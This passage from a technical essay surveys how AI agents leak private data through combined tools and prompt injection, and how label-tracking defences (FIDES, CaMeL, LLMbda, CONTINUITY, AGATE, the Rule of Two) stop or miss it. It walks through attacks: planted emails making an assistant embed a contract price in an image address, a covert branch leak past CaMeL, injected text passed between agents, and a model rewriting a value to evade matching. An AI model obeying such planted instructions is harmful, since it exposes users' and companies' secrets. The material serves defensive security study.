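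An agent can leak sensitive information even when no single tool returns any. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that prepares an expense report for the user's manager. The assistant finds a restaurant receipt, a lunch in the calendar, a recruiter's contact card and a search about non-compete clauses. Together these suggest that the user had an interview with a competitor, and the assistant includes that inference in the report.

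The researchers built each of 300 such cases by splitting a sensitive conclusion into harmless facts. They tested six models and reported an average leakage rate of 62.1%, with GPT-5.2 lowest at 35.3% and a version of Qwen3 highest at 79.3%. But these rates include cases in which the model's answer didn't reveal the conclusion. After each answer, the researchers asked the model whether the conclusion could be fully inferred from the evidence, and they counted a "yes" as a leak. Since they had built every case so that the conclusion could be inferred, a model that reasoned well and answered honestly would count as leaking.

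The better measure of leakage is the share of answers that stated the conclusion, which averaged 31.0% and was 21.7% for GPT-5.2. It may still overstate disclosure to other people, because it can include answers that only the user sees. Prompts that discouraged combining facts reduced the overall rate from 62.1% to 25.1%, but task completion fell from 98.1% to 85.5%. This drop is unsurprising, since much of what people want from an assistant is combining facts from several places.

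### Why the percentages cannot be combined

Some of these studies measure whether a dangerous flow exists, others measure whether an attacker can trigger it, and others measure whether an agent broke a rule about who may know what.

| Study | What counts as a case | Result | Why it isn't a general leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | A server has at least one tool that could serve in a chain | 27.2% of servers | Nothing has to leak |
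| Wu and colleagues | Hostile input reaches a risky operation | 365 vulnerabilities | ChainFuzzer tuned the user's request |
| Li and colleagues | An agent copies a secret that the task didn't require | 11.5% to 41.3% of runs | The new location may still be private |
| Baek and colleagues | A run breaks at least one safety criterion | 0% to 63.5% of runs | There were only 12 tasks, and one involved a pushy customer |
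| Guo and colleagues | A protected detail reaches the wrong recipient | 32.5% to 94.4% of tasks | Another agent had already leaked on every task |
| Qiao and colleagues | A model states a sensitive conclusion or confirms it when asked | 35.3% to 79.3% of cases | Confirming a conclusion isn't disclosing it |

Averaging these results would be meaningless because they count different things, from servers to runs. Even results for the same software differ widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro made avoidable copies of secrets in 27.1% of runs in one study and leaked on 79.3% of tasks in another. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a framework for building agents, had a leakage rate of 0.48% in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*. Its rate was 45.0% with GPT-6 Astra and 88.1% with Grok 4.6 on the tasks that Guo and colleagues selected.

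Comparisons within one study are safer. Guo and colleagues gave every combination the same tasks, and Claude Opus 5 leaked on 32.5% of them in Claude Code and 43.6% in OpenClaw. A company that changes its agent software should therefore repeat its leak tests, even if it keeps the same model.

### Evidence of real attacks

None of these studies measures how often attackers use such chains. For attacks with planted text, one can write the rate of successful attacks per task as

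r = a × s

where a is the share of tasks in which the agent reads an attacker's text, and s is the chance that the text then causes a leak. Experiments estimate s by making sure that the agent reads the text, which sets a to 1. In the ten-chain test by Zhao and colleagues, s was 36%. If one real task in 100,000 involved such text, that would mean 3.6 leaks per million tasks, but the one in 100,000 is invented. Nobody has published a good estimate of a.

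Few actual thefts have been publicly documented. Li and colleagues list several real-world incidents involving MCP, including a flaw in Asana's server that exposed project data from about 1,000 organisations. That flaw was an ordinary bug, in which the server failed to keep customers' data apart. They also cite an injection against GitHub's official server that could extract private code, but this was a demonstration by security researchers. There is no record of anyone exploiting any of the Copilot chains described earlier.

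The clearest evidence of planted text in real use is still the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft reported. Their makers wanted assistants to recommend them, not to give them data. The buttons show that ordinary businesses, not only researchers, will write instructions for other people's assistants when they expect to profit.

The lack of reported thefts could mean that criminals still find older methods easier, or that victims don't notice. The companies that run the assistants and the approved hosts are in the best position to find out, because their servers often record any requests that carried stolen data. They could search those records for known attack patterns and publish the number of matches, even if it is zero.

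## Controlling flows across the whole system

In the office assistant, no component has information about both the origin and the destination of the contract price. Information-flow control closes that gap by attaching labels to each piece of data to record how secret and how trustworthy it is. Anything derived from the data inherits its labels.

### Labels from source to sink

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post from June 2026, describes the method in three steps:

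1. **Label.** Every source attaches a label with two parts. One is trusted or untrusted, depending on who could have written the data. The other is the set of people who may read it.
2. **Combine.** Anything derived from several inputs is untrusted if any input was, and only people who may read every input may read the result.
3. **Check.** Before data reaches a sink, ordinary code compares the label with the sink's rule.

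With t for trust and R for the set of permitted readers, the second step is

(t₁, R₁) combined with (t₂, R₂) = (untrusted if t₁ or t₂ is, R₁ ∩ R₂)

and a sink with audience A may receive data labelled (t, R) only if everyone in A is also in R. Since nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced a model's output, the output normally gets the combined label of the whole context.

In the office assistant, the labels would look like this:

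| Data | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The outsider's email | Untrusted | The employee and the outsider |
| The memo with the highest price | Trusted | The employee and the purchasing team |
| The model's answer, written with both in the context | Untrusted | The employee |

The employee is allowed to read the answer, so the window displays it. The image request would send part of the answer to the image host, whose audience includes the outsider. The outsider isn't allowed to read the answer, so the check blocks the request. The check works even if nothing detects the planted directions or the price in the web address, but somebody has to record the image host's audience correctly.

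Suppose the employee asks the assistant, in the same conversation, to confirm Tuesday's meeting with the supplier. The message contains only a day and a time, but the model wrote it with the memo in its context. Only the employee is therefore permitted to read it, and the mail tool blocks it.

Microsoft gives a similar example in which the refusal is right. An agent answering a user's mail reads a colleague's preview of the quarterly sales, then drafts a reply that might well contain the figures to someone who isn't allowed to see them. The labels are the same in both cases, so the check can't let the meeting through and still block the sales figures.

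A policy can also restrict a sink to trusted data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that the rule about readers limits what an injection can disclose but doesn't stop the injection. If only trusted data may trigger an important action, the injection can't trigger it. However, this rule would also block the employee's message about Tuesday, because the outsider's email is in the context.

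### FIDES: hiding untrusted text from the planner

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a system called FIDES to reduce this drawback. It does so mainly by keeping restrictive data out of the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls, so the planner's context stays trusted for longer.

When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context, the controller stores the data under a variable name and shows the planner only the name. The planner can pass that name to a later tool, and the controller fills in the contents after checking the labels. To get something from the hidden text, such as a summary, the planner can query a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools, and the answer is stored in another variable. Willison had proposed this division of labour in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. The planner can also read a variable directly, but its context then takes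 on the variable's label.

Suppose the user wants to send a colleague a summary of the latest three emails on Slack. The planner can fetch the emails, request the summary and send it without reading the emails. A hostile email could spoil the summary, but it couldn't change the recipient or add another message.

Some tasks depend on what an email contains, for example "if someone has asked for a meeting, put it in my calendar". For these, FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no and let the planner see the answer. A single yes or no is too short to contain an instruction, but it can still leak part of a secret. A company that lets such answers out would therefore also have to limit their number. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because most of the tasks didn't need it.

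They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, using GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES without label checks, and never against FIDES with the checks. These counts exclude cases that the team judged AgentDojo had scored wrongly or that FIDES's policies allowed. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks succeeded against the full system. The attacks used fixed wording, which matters less here than it did for the classifiers, because rewording an email doesn't change its label.

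The cost was high. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

If we average the four environments equally, label checks cut an ordinary agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%, and hiding data raised it only to 50%. In the travel environment, FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent with checks. Many travel tools could safely work with untrusted data, so the checks didn't lower the ordinary agent's completion rate there, whereas GPT-4o often mishandled FIDES's variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Current models would presumably do better, but no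 model can complete a task that the policy forbids, such as the several banking tasks that ask the agent to read a file and do what it says.

The test favored FIDES in one respect. The team marked a field as untrusted if the benchmark contained an attack on that field, so the labels covered every place an attack could come from. A company using FIDES has to identify those places itself.

As published, FIDES also has an important gap for leaks like EchoLeak. It checks tool calls but treats the answer to the user as harmless, so it would let the office assistant's image load. Costa and colleagues mention that the check can cover answers too. Microsoft's later post suggests treating displayed links as public sinks unless their hosts are on an approved list, but in EchoLeak the host was on the list.

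Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports and reads a hostile one. The agent may be fooled into opening a file of passwords, but because the file's contents are private, the agent can't post a public comment afterwards unless a person approves. The feature is still experimental, and it treats data from any unlabeled tool as trusted and public. This default is risky because forgetting to label one tool can open a path that the labels were supposed to close. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse the default.

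Labels can also be too coarse. GitHub's server for agents now labels everything from a private repository as trusted, which would be wrong for a customer's bug report that an employee had pasted there.

### CaMeL: fixing the program first

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025 and published at the SaTML conference in 2026, goes further by deciding what the agent will do before it reads anything untrusted. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The planner sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a complete Python program. An interpreter then runs the program and passes any untrusted text to a quarantined model. Every value carries labels, called capabilities, that the interpreter uses to decide where the value may go. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL's policies are Python functions that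 the interpreter runs whenever the program calls a tool.

For the employee's question about the renewal, the program might be:

1. Find the latest email about the renewal.
2. Find the memo about the contract.
3. Ask the quarantined model for a short report based on both.
4. Display the report.

The program is already fixed when its first step reads the outsider's email, so the email can't add a fifth step. It can still affect the wording of the report, and the quarantined model might follow the email's instructions and write an image address containing the price. A fixed program therefore wouldn't have stopped this leak. The capabilities could have, because the report inherits the memo's restrictions, but only if someone had written a policy for images in displayed text.

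CaMeL gives the planner less freedom than FIDES does. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out that a CaMeL plan can't depend on results that arrive along the way, whereas a FIDES planner can look at the data and accept tighter restrictions afterwards. Before any tool runs, CaMeL's planner has to write the code that will read the tool's output, so it must already know the output's format.

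Later tests by other groups agree that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks and that agents using it complete far fewer tasks:

| Test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* (2026), all of AgentDojo | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, AgentDojo's banking tasks | 0 of 588 | 37.5% with each of two models |
| *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), newly generated cases | 2.5% | 27.5% |

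The first two completion rates come from runs without an attack. *SecureClaw* presents a rival system that completed 59 of the 97 tasks, and it ran CaMeL through an adapter that may have reduced CaMeL's performance. The percentages in *The Devil is in the Context* are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests 40 cases and a single successful attack. Another defence in that test had a 7.5% attack success rate and completed 90% of the tasks. The difference between one successful attack and three is too small to rank the two defences on security, but they differ greatly in usefulness.

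Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL with its policies switched off. It then completed 67% of the banking tasks with one model and 71% with the other, so most of the loss came from the policies rather than from having to plan ahead.

The fixed program gives some protection even without the policies. In 97 of 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attack needed a step that the program had no reason to contain. For instance, a program that summarises recent payments doesn't need to make one. The policies matter for the other 47 pairings, but they also stopped an attack among the 97. When asked to follow a file's instructions precisely, CaMeL's planner wrote a program that could run whichever tool the file named, which gave control back to whoever had written the file. The attack failed when the policies were on.

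Planning ahead lowers task completion less for better models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. It lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They didn't measure how much adding policies would lower completion. A better planner can avoid that loss only when the policies permit some way to do the task.

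### Secrets that leave through a branch

A program can reveal a secret without copying it. If it sends an email only when a customer's balance is above some threshold, anyone who receives the email learns something about the balance. CaMeL blocks this simple case, because the decision to send depends on private data. Garby and colleagues found that it misses a roundabout version:

1. Set two public variables, *rich* and *flag*, to true.
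2. If the balance is above the threshold, set *flag* to false.
3. If *flag* is still true, set *rich* to false.
4. If *rich* is true, send the email.

When the balance is high, the program skips the assignment in the third step. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when a branch changes it, so *rich* stays public and the program sends the email. When the balance is low, *rich* becomes false and the program sends no email. The email again reveals whether the balance is high, and the interpreter detects no violation. Computer scientists have known about this problem in label tracking for decades.

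An outsider can't write such a program, since the planner writes it before reading any of the outsider's text. But the planner could produce something similar by accident, which becomes more likely as programs get more complicated. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports an average of about 40 branches in plans for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, compared with 3.7 in plans for AgentDojo tasks.

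CaMeL also doesn't label information that passes through its retry loop, which runs outside the interpreter and prompts the planner to try again when a program fails. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt can depend on a secret, so each retry can pass one bit of that secret to the next attempt. Repeated retries could in principle leak the whole secret.

FIDES is deliberately not designed to prevent this kind of leak. It restricts the data that goes into a tool call, but an outsider who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something. Costa and colleagues considered requiring noninterference instead, but concluded that it would essentially forbid every call an outsider could observe once the agent had read anything secret. Labels also do not solve the more general problem that some leaks show up only when one compares several runs.

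Garby and colleagues closed the gaps they found in CaMeL by designing LLMbda, a small programming language that tracks labels through every operation, including retries. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language and verified the proof in Lean, a proof checker. The guarantee allows for the randomness of language models but doesn't cover what an outsider can learn when a program fails to finish. It also assumes that the labels on the sources are correct.

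### Labels that spread to everything

Labels only get stricter as data mix, so in a long task everything tends to end up with a strict label, which researchers call label creep. In the Claude chat app, for example, every new conversation starts with private data in the context. Label checks would have stopped Paul's coffee-shop attack at the first link, but the same rule would also have kept Claude from opening any outside web page in any conversation.

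Better design helps to some extent. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) simulated agent systems of different sizes and layouts. How much the labels reduced usefulness was closely associated with the layout and with how the tools were divided among the agents, but no layout removed the problem. For example, a company could give the memo to one agent and the supplier's correspondence to another, but it would eventually want an answer that draws on both.

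Another approach is to work out which inputs affected an output and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) does this by estimating which data flowed into each tool call. With a small open model as the agent, it removed half of the unnecessary labels but missed a real flow in 3.9% of episodes. This might be acceptable for an assistant that arranges meetings, but it replaces a firm rule with a small chance of leaking, which is more serious for an assistant that handles takeover plans. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each source. These would help more with long documents than with short secrets.

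### Deciding what may leave

A useful assistant has to tell outsiders some things, so someone must write rules for declassification, the deliberate release of data that its label would otherwise block. For the office assistant, one rule might let it tell a supplier the time of a meeting that the employee has already accepted. Ordinary code, rather than the model, should take the time from the calendar and put it into a fixed sentence. If the model writes the sentence with the memo in its context, the rule would need a check for a price hidden in the wording.

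Microsoft's sample policy for Teams messages is an example of a general rule. It lets the agent send a message if the context is trusted. Otherwise, the agent must ask the user unless every member of the channel is a permitted reader. Users can therefore share their own files, but a stranger's text can't cause the agent to share them. Security researchers call this robust declassification. The policy doesn't protect against the agent's own mistakes. If GPT-6 Astra put a job candidate's criminal record into an update for a manager, as it did in tests by Guo and colleagues, the policy would allow the message as long as the context was trusted.

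Rules about trust also need exceptions. For example, an agent that pays invoices has to take the amount from a document that someone else wrote. In LLMbda, a program can do this only with an explicit command, called an endorsement, that accepts an untrusted value for a particular use. Garby and colleagues built a banking agent that writes its endorsements into its plan before reading any outside data. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice the rate of CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

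In both of those runs, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't prevent this, because the user had authorised the file to determine the payment. Removing endorsements stopped the attack but lowered the completion rate from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another.

The planner writes these endorsements itself, so a careless plan could accept too much, but a reviewer can search a program for every endorsement in it. Garby and colleagues contrast this with FIDES's exception for short answers, where a reviewer looking at a single run can't tell an intended release from a leak.

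### Secure agents that become insecure together

Security controls are components too, and connecting them can create the same kind of weakness they are supposed to prevent. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents that each ran CaMeL with no extra policies. One coordinated the work, one read a database, and one sent messages. The user asked for a summary of the job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and an attacker had planted instructions in the database.

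The first two agents treated the database text as data. The coordinator then put the summary into a sentence asking the third agent to send it. The third agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request, so its planner read the planted instructions and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. No agent broke its own rule, but the "untrusted" label was lost when the coordinator passed the summary to the third agent.

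The team proved that this weakness is general. If agents can pass any tool's result to one another, and at least one tool returns untrusted data, some request will let that data change what the system does. The fix is to send instructions and data separately, with an interpreter that keeps anything from a tool out of the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and none with the fix. The fix also lowered the completion rate on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

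### CONTINUITY: contracts between controls

Zheng and Yang, the founders of the security company ZAST.AI, address the same problem in *CONTINUITY* (September 2026) for controls of different kinds, such as a label tracker, a policy gateway and an approval service. They examine cases where a label, an approval or another fact that a decision relied on is lost or changed between two controls.

Their main example is a payment. A policy gateway approves a transfer to "merchant 9", which is an alias for a bank account. An adapter, the program that converts requests into the bank's format, has to replace the alias with an account number. Suppose the adapter is faulty or an attacker controls it, and it inserts the attacker's account. The later controls then find nothing wrong:

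- The adapter's digital signature is genuine.
- The operation is still a payment, which the policy allows.
- The final permit matches the payment exactly, because the permit service issued it after the adapter had changed the account.

None of them checks whether the new account belongs to merchant 9.

In CONTINUITY, each component has a contract with four parts:

C = (A, G, P, M)

A is what the component assumes about its input, and G is what it guarantees about its output. P lists the fields it must leave unchanged, and M lists the changes it may make and the evidence each one needs. The adapter assumes that the gateway has authorised the payment, and it guarantees a usable account number. It must leave the amount unchanged, and it may replace the alias with an account number only if it has a signed statement from a trusted directory that the alias belongs to that account. A separate program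 verifies the evidence and checks that earlier components have guaranteed whatever each component assumes. Just before the payment, the last component checks again that the permit is current and unused.

Zheng and Yang ran 2,560 tests, injecting 20 variants of each of 32 kinds of fault in each of four areas, including email and payments. With CONTINUITY in place, none caused a harmful effect. The strongest incomplete configuration, which combined a policy gateway with a permit for the exact final action, let 65.6% through. CONTINUITY also completed all 700 legitimate tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous ones for a decision.

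The authors wrote this conformance test themselves to check whether their program enforces their rules against faults they thought of. It does not measure how often real attacks succeed. The test used no language model, and the incomplete configurations were simplified ones that the authors built for comparison. The 20 variants added little, because 65.6% is exactly 84 of the 128 combinations of a fault and an area. A different list of faults would have produced a different figure.

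The tests in which Zheng and Yang removed one check at a time are more informative. Of the 128 combinations, 24 became harmful again without the contract checks, and eight did without the check on the directory's statements. This is decent evidence that the contracts block harmful combinations that the other controls miss. The guarantee depends on an honest directory and on every payment or message passing through the final check. They also warn that CONTINUITY doesn't stop leaks through text that the agent is allowed to write. CONTINUITY would help the office assistant only if the assistant's designers treated loading an image as an action with a protected destination.

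### Two other checks on combined tools

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues), also from September 2026, tries to make such checks work across different agent programs. In its example, maintenance instructions tell an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a file into a public DNS record. The value is really the server's access key. The agent is allowed to read the file and update the record, so a check on permissions alone would allow both steps.

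AGATE checks separately whether someone authorised the action and where its data came from. An approval covers one exact request, so changing the recipient requires a new approval. To trace data, AGATE stores fingerprints of text fragments the agent has read and looks for the same fragments in outgoing requests. This avoids some label creep, since a message about Tuesday's meeting contains nothing from the memo. But a model can defeat the check by rewriting a value, and the team's own tests included such a bypass. The matching also blocked harmless work, with AGATE denying at least one request in six of eleven legitimate file-processing scenarios. The team collected 153 records of attacks, some with only one step, but this isn't the number of attacks AGATE stopped.

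*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system that decides, before the agent starts, which tools may work together. Each tool has a policy that states how sensitive its data may be, whether it can send data out and which parts of the network it may run in. The system combines the policies by taking the strictest value of each, so adding a tool can never loosen the combined policy. It rejects any combination that includes both confidential data and a tool that sends data outside. While the agent works, the system tracks the most sensitive data the agent has touched and ends the session before a call that would break the combined policy.

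It considers the whole set of tools at once because checking them in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose one tool may run in network zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Every pair shares a zone, but no zone is open to all three.

The researchers tried this on 16 policies they wrote for 32 tools. In the default mode, where every tool needs clearance for the most sensitive data in the session, the system blocked 79.2% of policy pairs and 95.5% of triples. A looser mode blocked 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples. These figures count combinations in a catalogue, many of which nobody would use, so they don't measure how many attacks the system would stop or how much work it would prevent. Still, if a company's tools resembled the catalogue, its employees would soon ask for exceptions.

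Each of these systems could stop the office assistant's leak, and each has a weak point that would let it through.

| System | What it checks | How the price could still get out |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES and CaMeL | Whether a sink's audience may read the data | Nobody has written a rule for images in answers |
| CONTINUITY | Whether each change to an action has valid evidence | The answer window isn't one of the protected sinks |
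| AGATE | Whether outgoing text matches something the agent read | The model rewrites the price |
| Schneider and colleagues' system | Whether the tools' policies are compatible | Someone has classified the answer window as internal |

In three of the four rows, the weak point is a person's decision about the answer window.

### What an injection adds

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, published in November, proposes a standard that doesn't need a release rule for every task. It compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and the same guard, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if, for any two values s and s′ of the private data,

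the attacker can tell s from s′ with the real agent ⇒ the attacker can tell them apart with the reference agent

Suppose Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. A stranger's email contains the instruction "send your calendar", and the agent obeys. The stranger could have gotten the calendar by asking for a meeting, so this isn't a leak under Dongol's definition, although noninterference would forbid it. If the email also gets the agent to send a password reset code, that is a leak, because the reference agent would never send the code.

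The plan therefore takes the place of a release policy. This saves a lot of work, but the standard then allows any leak already in the plan. If Alice had carelessly told her agent to attach her private notes to every reply, the agent would still count as relatively secure.

Dongol proves that a simple guard makes every agent with a plan fixed in advance relatively secure against an attacker who sees the messages the agent sends. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the guard permanently removes every tool that planted instructions could use. The proof assumes that each planted instruction triggers only one tool call, and that the moment when the model obeys doesn't depend on the secret. The proof checker Isabelle has verified the result.

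The agent has to lose its sending tool before it reads the email. If it reads the email and then a secret while it still has the tool, the email can make it send the secret. Withdrawing the tool after the agent reads the email but before it reads the secret may also be too late, because the agent's memory could already contain another secret.

Approvals can also leak information through timing. Suppose Alice approves the exact text of a reply, and planted instructions tell the agent to send some private data instead. The guard allows this only if the private data is identical to the approved reply. The same reply arrives either way, so someone who sees only the messages learns nothing. But when the two are identical, the reply goes out one step early, and an attacker who can measure that learns that they match.

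The proof doesn't cover agents whose model chooses each step as it goes, which is how the office assistant and many real products work. It also doesn't cover tools whose replies depend on the request, such as Paul's website, which generated each page when Claude requested it. A guard that refuses everything is relatively secure, so a company has to measure separately how much work still gets done. In the office assistant, such a guard would turn off images and outgoing mail before the assistant read the outsider's email. The price would stay inside the company, but the employee would have to write to the supplier about Tuesday's meeting without the assistant's help.

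## Reviewing the whole data path

Every system-wide control depends on someone knowing what the components do with data. For instance, a label check on the office assistant's images works only if someone has recorded that the image host shows incoming requests to its customers. Reviewers of the whole data path collect such facts by asking what enters the context, what leaves it, and who can influence each.

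### The procedure

1. List every source. For each one, write down who can put text into it and who may read what it returns.
2. List every sink by its effect, not its purpose. The list should include anything that someone could observe, such as displayed images, link previews, name lookups and logs, as well as tools that send messages.
3. Mark which sources and sinks can be active in the same session. A memory or a log carries text from one session to another, so it counts as active in both.
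4. Compute the paths from sources to sinks.
5. Choose a cut, which is a set of changes that breaks every path the company can't accept.
6. Repeat the review when any part changes.

For the fourth step, let R(s) be the people who may read source s, and A(k) the people who can observe sink k. Data from s can leak through k if both are active in one session and

A(k) contains someone who is not in R(s)

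This makes the same comparison as label tracking, but once for the whole design instead of for each piece of data. A(k) has to include people further downstream, such as the owner of a server that an approved host contacts, and the closure calculation can find them. An outsider who can write to any source in the session can direct a leak, even if that source contains nothing secret.

### The office assistant, reviewed

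The office assistant has three sources and five sinks. The answer window and the log viewer each count as several sinks because their text, images and links reach different people.

| Item | Role | Who can influence it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's question | Source | The employee, and the author of anything they paste in | The employee |
| Mailbox | Source | Anyone who knows the address | The employee, and the other people on each message |
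| Private files | Source | Staff with editing rights | Staff with permission to open them |
| Text in the answer window | Sink | The model | The employee |
| Images in the answer window | Sink | The model, within the approved hosts | Approved hosts and their customers |
| Links in the answer window | Sink | The model | The owner of any website the employee opens |
| Text in the log viewer | Sink | The model, and everyone who can write to a source | All signed-in developers |
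| Images in the log viewer | Possible sink | The model | The owner of any website |

The last row is uncertain because the log viewer's specification doesn't say whether it displays answers with their formatting. A reviewer can test this by having the assistant write an answer that includes an image hosted on a test server, then opening that conversation in the log viewer. If the test server then receives a request, the sink is real.

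Name lookups don't need their own row here, because anyone who can observe them can also observe the request that follows. They would need one if a firewall blocked the log viewer from contacting outside websites but still allowed name lookups.

One question can trigger both the mail search and the file search, and the log keeps everything, so all these items can be active together. Three sources and five sinks make 15 pairs. The employee may read all three sources, so the three pairs that end in the answer window's text are harmless. The other 12 pairs end in the remaining four sinks, and the reviewer can examine these by tracing one secret, the contract price, to each sink.

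| Path of the contract price | Who receives it | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Memo, answer, image in the answer window | The outsider, as a customer of the image host | An outsider plants an email, and the employee asks about the renewal |
| Memo, answer, image in the log viewer | The outsider's own server | The same, and a developer opens the conversation |
| Memo, answer, link | The outsider's own server | The same, and the employee clicks the link |
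| Memo, context, text in the log viewer | Developers who may not open the memo | The employee asks an ordinary question, and a developer opens the conversation |

Data can reach the developers without an attacker, so reviewers who looked only for planted text would miss this path. The company could close it by letting developers open a conversation only after the employee has shared it, but this would slow down repairs.

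For the three paths that an outsider can direct, the company could restrict the sinks or separate the sources.

| Cut | What remains possible | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Neither window loads an image from an address the model wrote, and outside links appear as plain text | The employee copies an outside address into a browser by hand | Pictures from the web, and links that open with one click |
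| Outsiders' emails never share a conversation with internal mail or files | An employee pastes an outsider's text into an internal file | Any answer that needs both, including the one about the renewal |

As with EchoLeak, restricting the sinks limits the user less. However, a planted email could still distort the answer, for example by making the model report that the supplier has refused to negotiate. A company more worried about bad advice than leaks might prefer to separate the sources.

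Removing the outsider's image host from the approved list would not be a sufficient cut, because it would leave the other two paths open.

### When to repeat the review

If the company later gives the assistant a tool for sending email, the list gains at least two sinks: the recipient, who can read the message, and the recipient's software, which may load its images or fetch previews of its links. With three sources, that adds at least six pairs to check. The earlier 15 pairs stay the same unless the new tool also changes an existing part.

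*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives the example of a company that reviews a purchasing agent's permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to trust the agent's output, and an attacker who compromises one low-risk tool gains the power to change contracts and approve payments.

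Approved hosts can change without the company knowing, so it should also repeat the review on a schedule. In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) announced a mathematical proof that it presents as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

### Twenty tools and 6,840 triples

Testing every combination of tools would be an alternative to listing their effects, but the number of combinations grows too quickly. With n tools, the number of ordered sequences of k different tools is

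n × (n − 1) × … × (n − k + 1)

With 20 tools, there are 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ordered triples. Order matters because an agent may leak a private file if it opens a web page after reading the file, but not if it opens the page first.

If each test took ten minutes, a reviewer could test the 20 tools individually in an afternoon, but testing the triples would take 1,140 hours, more than half a working year. Adding a twenty-first tool would create another 1,140 triples. These counts leave out sequences that use a tool more than once, such as when Claude spelled out a name by calling its web tool ten times.

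Grouping the tools by their properties avoids most of this work. For each tool, the reviewer answers three questions:

- Can it return text that an outsider wrote?
- Can it return private data?
- Can an outsider observe anything about its use?

Checking 20 tools for three properties takes 60 yes-or-no answers, and each new tool adds three more. The answers sort the tools into at most eight groups. Tools in the same group can play the same part in a leak, so the reviewer can examine each group once. Suppose six tools return outsiders' text, eight others return private data, and five others have effects that outsiders can observe. There are 6 × 8 × 5 = 240 ways to choose one of each, but the reviewer only needs to find that a session with all 20 tools has all three properties. Turning off the five tools with observable effects would remove all 240 combinations.

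The groups don't distinguish between degrees of privacy, so a canteen menu and a takeover plan count as equally private. A company with several levels of confidentiality should therefore record who may read each tool's data, not just whether the data is private. The reviewer should also check whether a tool can save text for a later session or create a link that works for anyone, as in the Copilot Cowork attack.

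### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, condenses such a review into one rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

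If a task needs all three, the agent should not work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check has to validate what it does. The rule resembles the lethal trifecta but also covers attacks that trick an agent into deleting or altering something.

Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an invented assistant that reads and answers a user's mail.

| Properties kept | Restriction on Email-Bot | What the user gives up |
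|---|---|---|
| B and C | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | Help with mail from strangers |
| A and C | It has no access to sensitive data, for instance in a test environment | Help with the real mailbox |
| A and B | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Replies to strangers without interruption |

An agent's configuration can also change during a session. For example, it might do research on the web, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. That order is safe only if the restriction also covers images and links in the agent's answers, because any hostile web page it read is still in the context when it opens the files.

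Like the trifecta, the rule is easy to misapply if the designer looks only at tools. The office assistant has no tool for sending anything, but its image requests give it property C. The rule is therefore useful for stating the result of a review, but the designer needs to list the sinks first.

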